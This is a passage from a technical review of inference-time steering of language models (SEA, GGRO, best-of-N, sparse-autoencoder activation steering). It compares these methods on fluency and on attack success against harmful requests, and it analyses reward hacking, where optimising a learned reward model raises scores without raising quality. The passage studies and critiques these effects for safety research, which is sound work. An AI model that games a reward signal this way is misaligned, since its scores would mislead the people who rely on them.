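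Starting from random logits is the most extreme change in the table, because the updates have to build a response from noise instead of revising a readable draft. With four chains, this version had the lowest harmful rate of all. Yuan and colleagues explain that AdvBench drafts are often harmful, so they make poor starting points. A fluency rating for this version would be especially useful because it would show whether SEA can produce readable text without starting from a readable draft.

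### How many nudges GGRO needs

GGRO's entropy threshold controls how often it inserts a nudging token. Lin and Zhang varied the threshold on the first 100 HEx-PHI requests with the 8B model.

| Entropy threshold | Nudging tokens as a share of the response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.2% | 25% |
| 1.00 | 13.8% | 25% |
| 1.25 | 11.6% | 25% |
| 1.50 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 1.75 | 8.5% | 30% |
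| 2.00 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.50 | 3.1% | 38% |

*Results from Lin and Zhang. A higher threshold means fewer nudges.*

When the share of tokens nudged fell from 9.7% to 6.3%, successful attacks rose from 26 to 38 out of 100. In a 256-token response, the maximum in this test, that is a drop from about 25 nudges to 16. Raising the share from 9.7% to 16.2% prevented only one more attack.

The sweep doesn't show that frequent edits damage text. Successful attacks did not rise at the lowest thresholds, and Lin and Zhang did not measure fluency or helpfulness at any threshold. They edited at most 16.2% of positions, far below the 100% that SEA edits. GGRO's text might remain fluent if every position were edited, or it might lose fluency somewhere above 16.2%.

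Lowering the threshold increases the number of nudges, but it also shortens the segments, from about 32 tokens each at the highest threshold to about six at the lowest. The method uses the reward model to choose among eight versions of every segment, so shorter segments provide more chances to reject a harmful continuation. The fall in successful attacks could therefore come from the extra nudges, the extra selection or both.

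In a second test, about where to edit, Lin and Zhang replaced entropy with the probability of the most likely token, the signal that Fei and colleagues use in Nudging.

| Signal for where to intervene | Successful attacks on HEx-PHI | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 26.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% |
| Probability of the top token | 32.0% | 91.0% | 52.4% |

*Results from Lin and Zhang with the 8B model.*

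They conclude that entropy is better at finding the positions that matter, but they do not report the probability threshold or how many nudges it produced. If it triggered fewer nudges than the entropy rule, the difference could come from the number of nudges instead of their location. In the threshold sweep, going from 8.5% to 6.3% of tokens raised successful attacks from 30% to 38%, a range that includes the 32% in this test. A fair comparison would set the two thresholds to produce the same number of nudges.

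### Activation steering as indirect evidence

More direct measurements of fluency come from activation steering, which changes a language model's hidden states instead of its logits. A program adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer, and the remaining layers compute the logits from the result. Neither of the studies below uses a reward gradient, but both measure how the text changes when the program adds the vector more often or scales it up.

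Both take their vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as profanity. Moving the hidden state away from a profanity feature can make the model's text less toxic.

#### Steering on a coin flip

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is necessary to steer every token. At each position, they added the steering vector with probability $p$. They tried to make continuations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B less toxic, or to make them express fear or sadness.

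On Llama, steering half the tokens produced over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For emotions, steering about 70% of tokens produced over 75% of the full effect. On Gemma, steering 49% of tokens lowered the toxicity score by 0.237, and steering 87% lowered it by 0.263.

Eshraghi and colleagues also measured perplexity and repetition on Gemma's toxicity task. Both rose steadily as the program steered more tokens, and were at or near their highest when it steered every token. This is the best evidence here that the number of edits matters for fluency. Steering about half the tokens kept most of the effect on toxicity and damaged the text less than steering all of them.

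However, each push had the same strength throughout this test, so steering twice as many tokens also doubled the total amount of steering, and the results can't separate their effects. A second test steered every token and varied the strength. Perplexity and repetition stayed stable while the pushes were weak, then rose sharply beyond a certain strength, so fluency can stay stable even when every token is steered.

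The number of edits and their strength can also partly substitute for each other. When the program steered fewer tokens, the best strength was higher. Adding edits and strengthening them both moved the hidden states further from their normal values, so a sparse method that makes up for having few edits by making them much stronger could lose some of its advantage in fluency.

The way a program applies a push matters as well. In their main experiments, Eshraghi and colleagues used three safeguards:

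- They rescaled each steered hidden state to its original length.
- They capped how far it could move along the steering vector.
- They penalised tokens that the model had already used.

On part of Gemma's toxicity task, these safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. The repetition penalty would have lowered repetition even if nothing else had improved. The number of steered tokens was the same with and without the safeguards, so the difference can't come from sparsity.

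The published examples also contain errors from sparse steering. When the program steered every token to express fear, one continuation ended "But I don still coming back into the forest every day". When it steered half the tokens, the continuation still included the ungrammatical "I going to tell me going to be okay".

Eshraghi and colleagues tested whether location matters by comparing steering at random positions with steering a block of 64 positions at the start. On toxicity, random positions usually worked better when the share of steered tokens was similar. With about a quarter of tokens steered, the toxicity score fell by 0.193 for random positions and 0.108 for the opening block. On fear, the opening block did better, with a gain of 0.092 compared with 0.055 for random positions.

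For the opening block, the program made one random draw per response and either steered the whole block or left the response alone. The average therefore includes many unsteered responses. This complicates the comparison with random steering, which usually affected every response to some extent. Always steering a shorter opening would give a cleaner test.

Random positions worked better here than in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where they did worse than high-entropy positions in every setting. One reason may be that activation steering also affects later positions. A transformer reuses the internal values it stored for earlier tokens, so a steered hidden state can still influence a position that the program doesn't steer. SIA changes only the choice of a token, so it affects later positions only if that token changes. Results about how many positions to edit may therefore not carry over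 from one kind of steering to the other.

#### The same intervention on two models

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) also used sparse autoencoders to reduce toxicity, in Gemma 2 2B and the older, much smaller GPT-2 Small. Constant steering changed the hidden state at every token. One conditional version steered the whole sequence only if some token activated a toxic feature, and the other steered only the tokens that activated one.

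GPT-4o mini rated 250 continuations as incoherent, somewhat incoherent or coherent. These ratings come closer to measuring fluency than the helpfulness scores for SEA and GGRO do.

On GPT-2, constant steering did not reduce fluency at a strength of 0.5, but at 1.5 and above, nearly all continuations were incoherent. Conditional steering preserved more fluency but removed less toxicity. On Gemma, fluency stayed roughly stable under constant steering, even at the highest strength of 2.5. The main exception on Gemma was a conditional version that steered whole sequences at a late layer, which produced noticeably more incoherent text at that strength.

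Constant steering edits every token on both models, so the difference in fluency between GPT-2 and Gemma can't come from the number of edits. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma may tolerate the edits better because it is larger, or that its differently designed sparse autoencoder may provide better vectors. Gemma's continuations were also only 20 tokens long, so errors had little time to build up.

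Their other measurements show that an indirect score can mislead. With constant steering at a layer near the middle of the network, GPT-2's toxicity fell almost to zero at strengths of 2.0 and 2.5, lower than with any other method they tested. But nearly all of its text was incoherent at those strengths, and incoherent text is rarely toxic. AdvBench has the same weakness as a test of SEA.

Accuracy also changed little. On seven standard benchmarks, constant steering at the highest strength lowered it by at most about 6% for GPT-2 and 2% for Gemma. SEA's higher MMLU-Pro score on the 8B model could therefore be real even if its prose was poor. The comparison is imperfect, though, because benchmarks of this type mostly check which of several given answers a model assigns the highest probability. In Lin and Zhang's tests, the model had to write out its reasoning, so incoherent text could more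 easily affect the answer.

### What a few well-chosen tokens can do

The number of steered positions can differ greatly from the number of changed words. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between the two in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and can change its next-token distribution at every position. They compared four models trained this way with the three Qwen base models they were trained from.

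The base and trained models had different top token choices at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions in the base model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five and was typically its second choice. The base model's entropy at these positions was about eight to thirteen times higher than elsewhere.

They then let the base model write, but replaced its token with the trained model's choice at three sets of positions or in three different ways:

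- When they made the replacement wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy matched the trained model's exactly.
- When they made it wherever the base model's entropy was above 1.2, accuracy matched or came close to the trained model's on two of the four pairs and improved substantially on the others. This changed or confirmed the token at 1.2% to 8.3% of positions.
- When they inserted a random token from the base model's top 20 instead, accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse.

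Both models always took their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's solution word for word. The exact match is therefore less informative than the small number of corrections needed. The entropy rule is a stronger test because it selected positions without using information about where the two models disagreed.

The random replacements provide the clearest evidence that the quality of the signal mattered more than the number of edits. They were about as rare as the successful corrections, but they used the wrong tokens, and the benefit disappeared. Hu and colleagues found a similar contrast among dense methods, where steering every position helped with a trained value model but often hurt with ARGS.

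Akgül and colleagues measured accuracy, not fluency, so their results don't show that frequent edits make text incoherent. Their replacement tokens also came from a complete language model, not from a reward gradient as in GGRO. The experiment is evidence that a few edits can be enough, but not that a reward gradient finds the right ones.

The term "dense" is of limited use because editing the probabilities at a position may not change which word is chosen there. The trained model can have different probabilities at every position and still choose the same word at 96% of them. A dense method with weak edits could behave the same way, and its text would probably stay close to the original. Researchers should therefore report how many tokens an intervention changes, as well as how many positions it edits.

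### An experiment to separate the four causes

The simplest useful test would fill the two gaps between SEA and GGRO.

| Kind of edit | A few uncertain positions | Every position |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the logits of a whole draft | SEA restricted to uncertain positions (missing) | SEA |
| Choose a token, then continue decoding | GGRO | GGRO with a nudge at every token (missing) |

All four versions would need the same base model, reward model, prompts and top-k mask. None could include a final rewrite, because the raters need to see the text as the edits left it. For both versions of GGRO, the base model should write the same number of tokens after each candidate before the reward model scores it. Otherwise, the reward model would also be scoring shorter segments in the denser version.

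If dense GGRO stayed fluent, the number of edits would not be the main problem. If restricted SEA was much more fluent than ordinary SEA, the number would matter for SEA's kind of edit. But sparsity could help GGRO's edits and still harm SEA's. Restricting SEA could make its text worse because unedited positions would keep their old words even when the words around them changed. For example, if the program could edit only the first word of "New York", it might produce "Los York".

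A second test would separate strength from number. It should use a method that writes from left to right, so that the program can calculate the KL divergence at each position and adjust the steering until it reaches a set value. For a response of 100 tokens, four conditions would be enough:

| Positions edited | KL divergence at each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
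| 100 | 4 | 400 |

*Proposed conditions.*

The two middle rows have the same total. If the ten large edits did more damage than the hundred small ones, the size of each edit would matter more than the number of edits. If the two were equally fluent, the total would predict fluency better. At some positions, it might be impossible to reach a divergence of 4 using only plausible tokens, and the researchers would need to report how often that happened.

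To test the effect of location, the program should make the same number of edits, with the same divergence, at the most uncertain, most confident, random and first positions. The same divergence can change a token's probability by different amounts. A divergence of 0.4 raises a token from 50% to about 91% where the model is split evenly between two tokens, but raises a token that starts at 1% to only about 19%. The test should therefore also record how many words change.

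The last comparison would vary whether the edits come from a reward gradient, a value model or random scores, while keeping their number, strength and location fixed. If random scores damaged fluency as much as the gradient did, the gradient's errors would not be the cause of the damage. If the gradient did more damage, it would be steering the model towards unusually bad tokens.

People who don't know which method produced a response should mark its ungrammatical or meaningless sentences, and researchers should also compute perplexity and repetition scores automatically. If one method leaves a broken sentence in 10% of responses and another in 20%, detecting that difference reliably would take about 200 responses from each. Researchers should also compare methods at similar rewards, since a method can preserve fluency by changing almost nothing.

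## Whether the reward gains are real and what gradients add

Comparing methods at equal reward is useful only if the reward reflects the quality of the text. All the steering methods raise a reward model's score, but part of the rise may be reward hacking, where the score goes up without a matching improvement in quality. Lin and Zhang claim that GGRO is less prone to this than best-of-N and that its gradients find good responses that sampling would miss. Yuan and colleagues deny that SEA's high rewards come from hacking.

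### Why selecting on reward can lower quality

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define reward hacking for methods with one adjustable setting, such as $N$ in best-of-N. Raising the setting increases both the average reward and the KL divergence from the base model. Hacking occurs if true quality falls once the setting passes some value, which they call the hacking threshold. They compare the cause to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the reward model often overrates the response it scores highest.

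Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and most wrong answers get 0, but 1% of all answers are wrong and convincing enough to get 2. Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if the samples include at least one correct answer and no convincing wrong one. The probability of this is $0.99^N - 0.79^N$.

| $N$ | Correct answers | Average reward |
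|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 83% | 1.13 |
| 64 | 53% | 1.47 |
| 256 | 8% | 1.92 |

*Best-of-N on an invented question.*

The fall comes from an error that affects only one answer in a hundred. If instead the reward model's errors and quality were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in reward would be a real gain in quality, and quality would keep rising with $N$.

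Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns, in which true quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. They call hacking inevitable, but the first pattern involves no hacking. Their theorem that quality has at most one turning point is stated for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, but it needs a further assumption. Suppose a response at reward percentile $u$ (from 0 to 1) has quality $1.08u - 1.92u^2 + u^3$. Best-of-N then has an average quality of 0.150 at $N = 1$, 0.160 at $N = 2$, 0.151 at $N = 10$ and 0.158 at $N = 100$, so average quality turns twice. The theorem would hold if a response's quality changed direction at most once as its reward percentile increased.

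Their experiments produced the rise and fall in practice. They treated an established reward model as the true measure of quality and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, sometimes with 25% of the labels flipped. Each small model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In several cases, the true score of the small model's top choice eventually fell as the sample grew.

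One remedy is to choose among the samples at random, with probabilities that increase with reward. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong only about its top 5% of responses, a well-tuned version of this rule improved the true reward by about 10% over best-of-N once $N$ reached about 50, but the tuning required some true scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only modest benefits from the same remedy in models that control robots, and no single setting worked best for both task success and safety.

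### What the theory implies for gradients

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a bound that shows how the benefit and the risk change with $N$. Let $\mu$ be an ideal policy that produces good responses, $R$ the maximum reward, and $\varepsilon^2$ the reward model's average squared error on the base model's responses. Coverage measures how readily the base model produces the responses that $\mu$ would choose:

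$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If $\mu$ always gives one particular response, and the base model produces it with probability 1%, then $C = 100$. Lower values mean better coverage. For large enough $N$, and ignoring constant factors, best-of-N falls short of the ideal policy's true reward by at most

$$\frac{R\, C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

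As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. Quadrupling $N$ cuts the first term to a quarter and doubles the second. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where best-of-N gets worse at roughly this rate.

They propose an alternative that reweights responses in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a cutoff. With more samples, its output approaches a fixed distribution, whereas best-of-N selects responses with increasingly extreme scores. On GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the alternative's accuracy stayed essentially stable or improved. *From Curiosity to Caution* also reports that best-of-N's accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell, but that it improved steadily with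 a penalty for unfamiliar responses.

These bounds on best-of-N help explain when a gradient might be useful, although they do not cover gradient methods. If good responses are rare, $C$ is large and best-of-N needs many samples. A gradient could find those responses with less computation. However, the gradient comes from the same reward model, so it adds no independent information about true quality.

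The reward model's average accuracy is also least informative for rare responses. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 1 point could be wrong by 10 points on a response that the base model writes 1% of the time, because $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$. A gradient method that reaches such responses therefore needs a reward model that remains accurate outside the base model's usual output.

### GGRO and best-of-N with more computation

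Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with best-of-N on questions from the MMLU-Pro validation set, using the 8B Llama model and the 8B Skywork reward model. They increased $N$ from 2 to 48 for best-of-N and the number of versions per segment from 1 to 8 for GGRO, and plotted the results against running time. Best-of-N's accuracy peaked and then declined, while its average reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, and its reward rose moderately before levelling off.

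The decline is consistent with reward hacking, but the curves may be based on too few questions to establish that. Lin and Zhang do not report how many they used. If they used the 210 questions from their main test, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Best-of-N was still useful despite the decline, since best-of-64 beat the unsteered model by 8.4 points in the main test.

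Lin and Zhang say GGRO's resistance comes from its gradients and its small number of candidates, but small candidate sets would also protect a method that used no gradients. Their plot doesn't include such a method, so it can't separate the effect of the gradients from that of the small candidate sets.

Choosing among fewer than ten candidates per segment can still add up to strong selection over many segments. Choosing the best of eight random samples produces a KL divergence of up to 1.20, so ten such choices in one response could produce a total of 12.0, compared with 2.9 for a single best-of-48 choice. These figures apply to segments sampled from the base model, so they don't measure GGRO directly.

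GGRO's reward may level off for the simpler reason that it starts repeating segments. Each nudging token determines the segment that follows it, the gradient for that segment and the next nudging token, so once a token recurs, the remaining versions repeat earlier ones. The eight versions may include only three or four different segments, in which case a higher limit would add computation without adding choices. Lin and Zhang could check this by reporting how many distinct segments the program generated. They could also raise the limit above eight, since GGRO's accuracy might peak later than best-of-N's.

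The evidence that GGRO improves coverage is also limited. Its segments received higher rewards on 50 MMLU-Pro prompts, but the reward model that scored them had also supplied the gradients. The result therefore shows that GGRO finds segments this model scores highly, which may or may not be better answers.

### Removing the gradient

Lin and Zhang test the gradient's effect more directly with an ablation that replaces GGRO's candidates with segments sampled from the base model. The reward model still chooses the best segment.

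| Test | GGRO | Without gradients | Difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, successful attacks (lower is better) | 26.0% | 38.0% | 12.0 points | ±7.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 95.0% | 93.0% | 2.0 points | ±6.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, accuracy | 54.0% | 52.9% | 1.1 points | ±9.5 |

*Results from Lin and Zhang with the 8B Llama model. The margins are calculated here and treat the two versions as independent samples.*

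For two versions with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this. The calculation uses 100 questions for ARC-Challenge, 210 for MMLU-Pro and 300 requests for HEx-PHI. Lin and Zhang do not state the number of HEx-PHI requests, but their percentages are consistent with 300.

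Only the safety difference is larger than its margin of error. Both versions answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more precise, but it still wouldn't show that the reasoning gains are real. The gap on each reasoning test is about two correct answers. Even if the gradient had corrected two answers and made none worse, two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

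On HEx-PHI, the gradient prevented a net 36 successful attacks. The paired test is least favourable if no attack succeeded against both versions, which would leave 192 requests with different outcomes. Even then, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Llama Guard 3 judged the results and did not guide the steering, so the gain is unlikely to come only from exploiting the Skywork reward model.

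The base model's performance before steering may explain part of the contrast between safety and ARC-Challenge. With a prefilled harmful opening, the model gives an unsafe response 54% of the time, and for some requests sampling may produce no safe segment to choose. On ARC-Challenge, it answers 84% of questions correctly, and ordinary samples usually include a good answer.

However, the ablation changes the decoding method as well as removing the gradient. The version without gradients samples its segments at random, while GGRO decodes greedily after each nudging token. A fairer control would start one segment with each of the base model's eight most likely tokens and then decode greedily. The reward model would choose among eight distinct candidates, with no backward passes. If this control also reduced successful attacks to 26%, the gradient would not be responsible for the gain.

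Sampling error also limits what the main results can show. Lin and Zhang report standard deviations across four runs on the same questions, which don't measure variation from the choice of questions. GGRO's gains over the unsteered model on the two reasoning tests are at least about as large as their margins of error, but its leads over best-of-64 on those tests are far smaller. Its safety lead over best-of-64 is 8.1 points, barely more than the 7.3-point margin of error.

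In SEA's ablation with four chains, removing the reward term more than tripled harmful responses on AdvBench, far more than chance would explain with 520 requests. The effect on truthfulness was inconsistent. For both methods, the evidence that reward gradients help is strong for safety and weak elsewhere.

### SEA's defence against the charge of reward hacking

Yuan and colleagues tested for reward hacking by asking three other language models to judge the responses. They also reported the KL divergence from the base model, reasoning that a method that achieves high quality while staying close to the base model is less likely to exploit the reward model.

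| Method | GPT-4o win rate | Qwen-Max win rate | DeepSeek-R1 win rate | Reported KL | $\log N - (N-1)/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 70.69% | 66.15% | 73.45% | 1.20 | 1.204 |
| Best-of-32 | 71.62% | 69.11% | 73.05% | 2.50 | 2.497 |
| Best-of-64 | 73.03% | 69.25% | 75.39% | 3.17 | 3.175 |
| Best-of-128 | 74.62% | 70.96% | 75.77% | 3.86 | 3.860 |
| Best-of-256 | 74.81% | 71.15% | 75.58% | 4.55 | 4.549 |
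| SEA | 90.45% | 91.31% | 93.21% | 3.91 | not applicable |

*Results from Yuan and colleagues. The last column is calculated here.*

The formula in the last column gives the divergence for a whole response. Rank the base model's responses by reward and let $u$ be the percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random response. The highest of $N$ samples has density $N u^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

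$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

All five best-of-N figures match to two decimal places, so Yuan and colleagues probably calculated them with this formula.

The best-of-$N$ formula cannot give a value for SEA, because SEA does not select from $N$ random samples. The paper doesn't explain how the value of 3.91 was obtained. Calculating it directly would require the probability of each final response under the whole SEA procedure. That probability is very hard to compute, because many different logit tables and rewrites could lead to the same text.

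The figure may be an average over positions, as SEA's per-position values suggest. If so, the total divergence for a 49-token response would be about 190, and best-of-N would need more than $10^{80}$ samples to match it. The claim that SEA stays about as close to the base model as best-of-128 is unsupported until Yuan and colleagues explain the calculation.

The win rates are better evidence that the gains are real. Three judges from different companies strongly preferred SEA's responses, which would be surprising if its rewards came mainly from quirks of one reward model. But SEA's responses get a final rewrite that best-of-N responses apparently don't, and the judges may be responding to the extra polish. Applying the same rewrite to the best-of-128 responses would test this.

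Lin and Zhang got a different result in their own set-up. In pairwise comparisons on HH-RLHF judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the 8B model, GGRO beat SEA 64.7% of the time and lost 28.0% of the time. The two tests used different models and different competing methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but SEA's high win rates don't carry over to every setting.

Tests with checkable answers show that reward can be a poor measure of quality. On 200 GSM8K problems, SEA had an average reward of 7.28 and best-of-64 had 1.78, yet SEA solved only two more problems. On MATH, increasing $N$ from 8 to 64 raised best-of-N's average reward from 4.84 to 7.41, while its correct answers fell from 39 to 32 out of 200. That decline could be due to chance, but the higher reward brought no visible improvement in accuracy.

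Two methods with similar average rewards can also differ greatly in safety. On AdvBench with the 1B base model, SEA without its reward term had an average reward of −7.26, almost the same as best-of-64's −7.16, but its harmful rate was 19.62%, compared with 43.85% for best-of-64.

### Time, memory and access

Lin and Zhang measured the time each method needed for 100 responses on each of three tests. They did not include SEA.

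| Method | HH-RLHF | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDS | 92.4 | 285.9 | 528.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 99.8 | 339.8 | 566.7 |
| Best-of-64 | 200.7 | 1,091.7 | 1,293.3 |
| ARGS | 211.6 | 637.7 | 1,455.0 |
| GGRO | 252.2 | 273.7 | 366.7 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 326.7 | 1,428.3 | 1,860.0 |

*Minutes for 100 responses with the 8B Llama model.*

GGRO was 3.5 times as fast as best-of-64 on MMLU-Pro but about 26% slower on HH-RLHF, where responses had at most 150 tokens. GGRO uses a higher entropy threshold on reasoning tests, so it makes fewer nudges, which saves time on long answers. Compared with CARDS, which also selects segments but uses no gradients, GGRO was 2.7 times slower on HH-RLHF, nearly equal in speed on ARC-Challenge and 1.4 times as fast on MMLU-Pro.

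GGRO generates about an eighth as many tokens as best-of-64 because it writes up to eight versions of each segment, but it uses the reward model more. Suppose a 1,000-token response has 40 equal segments, and the reward model processes all the text so far each time it scores a version. GGRO would pass about 164,000 tokens through the reward model, compared with 64,000 for best-of-64, and would also need backward passes. It can still finish sooner because a reward model processes many tokens in parallel, while a language model generates them one at a time.

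Hardware also changes the ranking. Lin and Zhang ran best-of-64 on a 48-gigabyte processor and, in the tests for which they report batch sizes, could generate only eight or sixteen samples at once. A larger processor could generate more in parallel, but GGRO has to finish each version before it can determine where to search next. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on two 80-gigabyte processors, best-of-64 took 7.3 seconds per response, while Lin and Zhang's figure for HH-RLHF works out at two minutes. The models and tasks also differed, but the size of the gap suggests that running times from one set-up are a poor guide to those on another.

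Yuan and colleagues also tried a faster version of SEA, with one chain and ten updates. It took 4.7 seconds per response, and 6.73% of its AdvBench responses were harmful, compared with 8.85% for best-of-64. That difference of about 11 requests could be due to chance. The full version's rate of 3.85% is clearly lower than best-of-64's, but that version took 9.2 seconds per response.

In Lin and Zhang's measurements, GGRO used less memory than best-of-64, with 32.0 gigabytes against 44.4 on HEx-PHI and 33.1 against 35.2 on HH-RLHF. Best-of-64's memory use depends on how many samples the program generates at once, so a smaller batch would save memory but take longer. SEA used about 35 gigabytes on both tests, and CARDS used 29.1 on both, about 3 to 4 less than GGRO.

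Gradient methods also need more access to the models. Best-of-N works with any model that returns text, including a commercial model whose API hides its logits, and with any program that returns a score. GGRO needs the base model's next-token distribution to calculate entropy, and a reward model whose weights are available for backpropagation. SEA needs to backpropagate through both the base model and the reward model.

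The need for a gradient restricts the choice of scoring method. A program that runs unit tests on code or checks a mathematical proof has no useful gradient, but best-of-N can use its result directly. Where such a program exists, it may protect against reward hacking better than a gradient from a learned reward model.

### A fair test of gradients

Researchers could isolate what gradients add by comparing GGRO with best-of-N, segment selection with random samples, and segment selection starting from the base model's most likely tokens. They should give every method the same time on the same hardware and tune its batch size. They should also test each method at several time budgets, since best-of-N may look worse at $N = 64$ than at a smaller $N$ that takes less time.

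The test would need far more questions than are used now. If gradients raise accuracy from 53% to 55%, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 9,800 questions for each version, with and without gradients, when each answers a separate set. If both versions answered the same questions and their results differed on 10% of them, about 2,000 questions would be enough.

The judges should be independent of the reward model that guides the steering. Researchers can score reasoning tests against the correct answers. For chat responses, people should compare the outputs without knowing which method produced them, and reward models from other families could provide a cheaper check. Researchers should also report response lengths, because a judge may prefer longer answers.

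A fair comparison of fluency has to hold reward equal, as scored by a reward model that no method used. Researchers could vary each method's strength and plot the share of responses with broken sentences against that reward. If GGRO had fewer broken sentences than SEA at every reward level, its advantage would not come simply from steering less. If selecting segments without gradients worked equally well with the same amount of computation, there would be little reason to run the backward passes.
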